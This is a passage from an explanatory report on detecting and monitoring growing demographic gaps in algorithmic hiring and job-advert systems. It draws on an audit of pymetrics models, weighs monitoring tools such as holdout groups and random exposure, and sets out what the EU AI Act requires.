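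However, the guidelines apply to each job separately, and the results differ at that level. Of the 772 positions with enough Black applicants to test, 10.62 percent had an adverse impact on Black applicants, even after correcting for multiple tests. The positions with adverse impact received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. If Black applicants to those positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed. By the same test, only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

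Pooling jobs can hide such a gap because a surplus in one job offsets a deficit in another. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each of two jobs. The first job's model recommends 30 Black and 50 White applicants, a ratio of 0.6. The second job's model recommends 70 and 60. Together they recommend 100 Black and 110 White applicants, a ratio of 0.91. The higher rate in the second job does not help the Black applicants whom the first model rejected.

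The true number of affected positions is probably higher, because about 60 percent of applicants didn't state their race and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants from the group in question. Even with 30 applicants, a test can reliably detect only a large gap. If a model recommends 58 percent of a large comparison group, a test with 30 people from the other group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap only if the model recommends about 33 percent of them or fewer. So an operator should report results for each job and in total, with the smallest detectable gap beside each result.

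Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they can't say whether the models broke the law or whether fairer ones would have worked as well. They also didn't test whether the gaps grew. The gaps could grow because pymetrics trained each model on at least 50 people who already did the job. After a few years of hiring from pymetrics' recommendations, some of those employees would be people an earlier model had chosen.

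Some harm is visible only when decisions are compared across employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were not recommended for any of them, more than would happen if the ten decisions were independent. Each employer sees only its own applicants, so only the vendor, or a regulator with access to its records, can monitor for it.

New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but its guidance appears to let vendors merge data from different employers and jobs before calculating the ratio. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate it for each position instead.

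### What a monitoring programme needs

These cases, and the experiments described earlier, suggest eight components for a system like the invented job site. They differ in whether they help to show that a gap is growing or what is causing it:

| Component | Is the gap growing? | What is causing it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of exposure | Yes, in what people see and choose | Separates exposure from choice | Storing a sensitive record of what each person saw |
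| Saved model versions | Shows which release changed the gap | Separates a new model from a new mix of users | Keeping old software working |
| Group labels | Necessary for any answer | Necessary for any answer | Loss of privacy, and errors in the labels |
| Random exposure | Shows whether interest is changing | Shows what people choose when they see the same things | Some less relevant adverts for everyone |
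| Permanent holdout group | Shows whether the system's contribution is growing | Separates the system from outside causes | Worse service for the same people for years |
| Surveys | Shows whether satisfaction is diverging | Shows whether people want what they click on | Users' time, and bias from those who don't answer |
| Thresholds set in advance | Decides how much growth requires action | No | Some false alarms and some missed gaps |
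| Someone with authority | No | No | Delayed releases and lost revenue |

Each time the job site shows an advert, it should record who saw it, whether they clicked, where it was on the page, which model chose it and what chance it had of appearing. If 20,000 people each see 100 adverts in a month, the record will have 2 million lines, which is a small file by modern standards. The site should also record the available adverts that it didn't show, because otherwise nobody can tell when some had no chance of appearing.

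A company that saves its old models can run them again later. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with 495 of its models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. The company had changed its software over the years, and the scoring worked for only 939 of the applicants. The job site could run last month's model and this month's on the same people. If the new model's lists differed more between men and women, the cause would be the retraining and not a change in who uses the site. The comparison would not show why the new model differs, because women might have changed what they click on for their own reasons.

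### Labels that contain errors

Measuring a gap between groups requires knowing, at least roughly, who belongs to each. Meta asks users for their gender and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It then adds random noise to the group totals so that nobody can work out an individual's race from them.

Errors in the labels usually make a gap look smaller. If the mislabelled people behave like the rest of their true group:

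measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of the first group that is mislabelled − share of the second)

If a fifth of the people in each labelled group actually belong to the other group, a true gap of 5 points is measured as 3 points, and the site needs nearly three times as many people to detect it. More accurate labels can also make the measured gap grow when the true gap hasn't changed. If the labelling errors are related to behaviour, for example because people in certain postcodes see different jobs, the measured gap can be too large or too small.

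An operator can check the labels by asking a random sample of users which group they belong to, then use the error rates to correct the estimate. The operator should keep the labelling method fixed, or recalculate earlier results whenever it changes. People who decline to answer may differ from those who answer, so every report should state the share of missing labels.

### A little randomness, and a group left alone

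Random exposure means giving a small share of places to adverts chosen by chance. The site loses few applications by doing this. If ranked adverts get applications 10 percent of the time and random ones 5 percent, filling one place in 100 at random reduces the site's applications by 0.5 percent. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women each see one randomly chosen engineering advert a month, the site can measure the monthly difference in their interest to within about 0.8 percentage points. The random advert has to appear in the same position for everyone.

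Random selection is more burdensome in hiring, because an employer would have to interview people the model had rejected. Pymetrics declined to recommend about 1.75 million applications in four years. Interviewing a random 1 percent of those would have meant about 28 extra interviews a year for the average employer, and would have provided evidence about rejected applicants that a hiring tool otherwise never gets.

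Random exposure measures what people want now, including any preferences the system has induced. A permanent holdout group, like Twitter's, shows what happens to similar people who have never used the deployed system. The site should assign a fixed share of each month's newcomers to the group and compare them with others who joined at the same time. It should also keep counting those who leave, or the comparison could miss part of the effect.

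What the system does after random assignment can also make the compared groups differ. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) examines tests in which Meta's algorithms choose who sees each advert, so the audiences can differ. The job site can avoid this by comparing everyone it assigned to each version, whether or not they saw a particular advert.

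Together, the two tools can measure an induced preference. If women in the holdout group apply to 8 percent of randomly chosen engineering adverts, and women who have used the ranked site for years apply to 5 percent, the site has caused the difference, because chance alone decided which version each woman used. Detecting a difference of this size takes about 1,100 women in each group. A site that holds out 1 percent of its users would therefore need about 110,000 women in all.

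A holdout group does little harm in total. If ranking raises applications by a quarter, holding out 1 percent of users reduces the site's applications by 0.2 percent. But that loss falls entirely on the same people, some of whom may miss a job they would have got. Letting them search the whole site freely would reduce the harm.

Surveys can show whether people are glad of what they chose, which neither tool measures. Twitter users, for example, said they would rather see less of the political content that ranking gave them. To be useful, a survey has to cover adverts from outside a person's usual list as well as those on it. Answers from 1,000 men and 1,000 women give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points on the difference between the groups. If one person in ten replies, the site has to ask 20,000 people to get that many answers.

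### Deciding before the alarm

The operator should choose the measure, the reference system and the size of gap that requires action before seeing any results. The job site might decide to investigate when the system-induced disparity passes 2 points and to stop retraining when it passes 4, using a test that allows continuous checking. Meta's targets suggest also weighting each result by the number of people affected, so that disparities in a few large campaigns aren't overlooked.

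Somebody then needs the power to stop a release, restore the previous model or change the ranking, even when that costs money. If a gap grows by 10 percent a month, it will grow by 21 percent during a two-month argument. Freezing the model during the investigation keeps retraining from widening the gap, though the model slowly goes out of date. When a vendor builds the model and an employer uses it, the contract has to specify which of them will act. Pymetrics, for example, trained the models, but its clients chose which employees the models learned from.

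The right action depends on the cause. If the holdout group shows the same growth as everyone else, changing the algorithm is unlikely to help. If it doesn't, the operator can reduce the system's contribution without overriding what people want. When the operator applies a correction, some users should stay on the uncorrected system for as long as that is lawful and safe, so that the operator can tell whether the underlying problem is shrinking.

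### What the EU's AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act will make parts of such a programme compulsory for some systems. Article 15 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. This clearly covers a model that updates itself in use. It is more debatable whether it covers a model that engineers retrain every month and release as a new version, although the feedback loop is the same.

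Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and to check that it still complies with the Act. Neither article requires a holdout group or random exposure, or says how large a gap is too large. A provider could therefore comply by running a monitoring programme that detects a growing gap but can't identify the cause.

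The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that filter job applications and place targeted job adverts, but not dating apps or ordinary news feeds. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they now take effect for the listed uses on December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards, or by August 2030 if it is meant for public authorities. It is unclear whether routine retraining counts as a substantial modification. If it doesn't, an old hiring tool could keep learning from its own decisions without ever coming under Article 15.

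The European Union has already changed its rules on sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added an Article 4a, which lets the providers and users of any AI system process data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias. Previously, this exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The exception now also mentions feedback loops, applying "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". A dating app like Breeze may therefore be able to measure the disparity it could only assume in 2023. The job site doesn't need the exception to compare men and women, because EU law doesn't class sex as sensitive data in this sense.

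The safeguards fit a single audit better than a permanent monitor. An operator must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data to anyone else, which makes independent checking harder. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. To follow a gap for years, an operator could keep only the totals for each group and retraining round, and delete the individual labels. Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk list.
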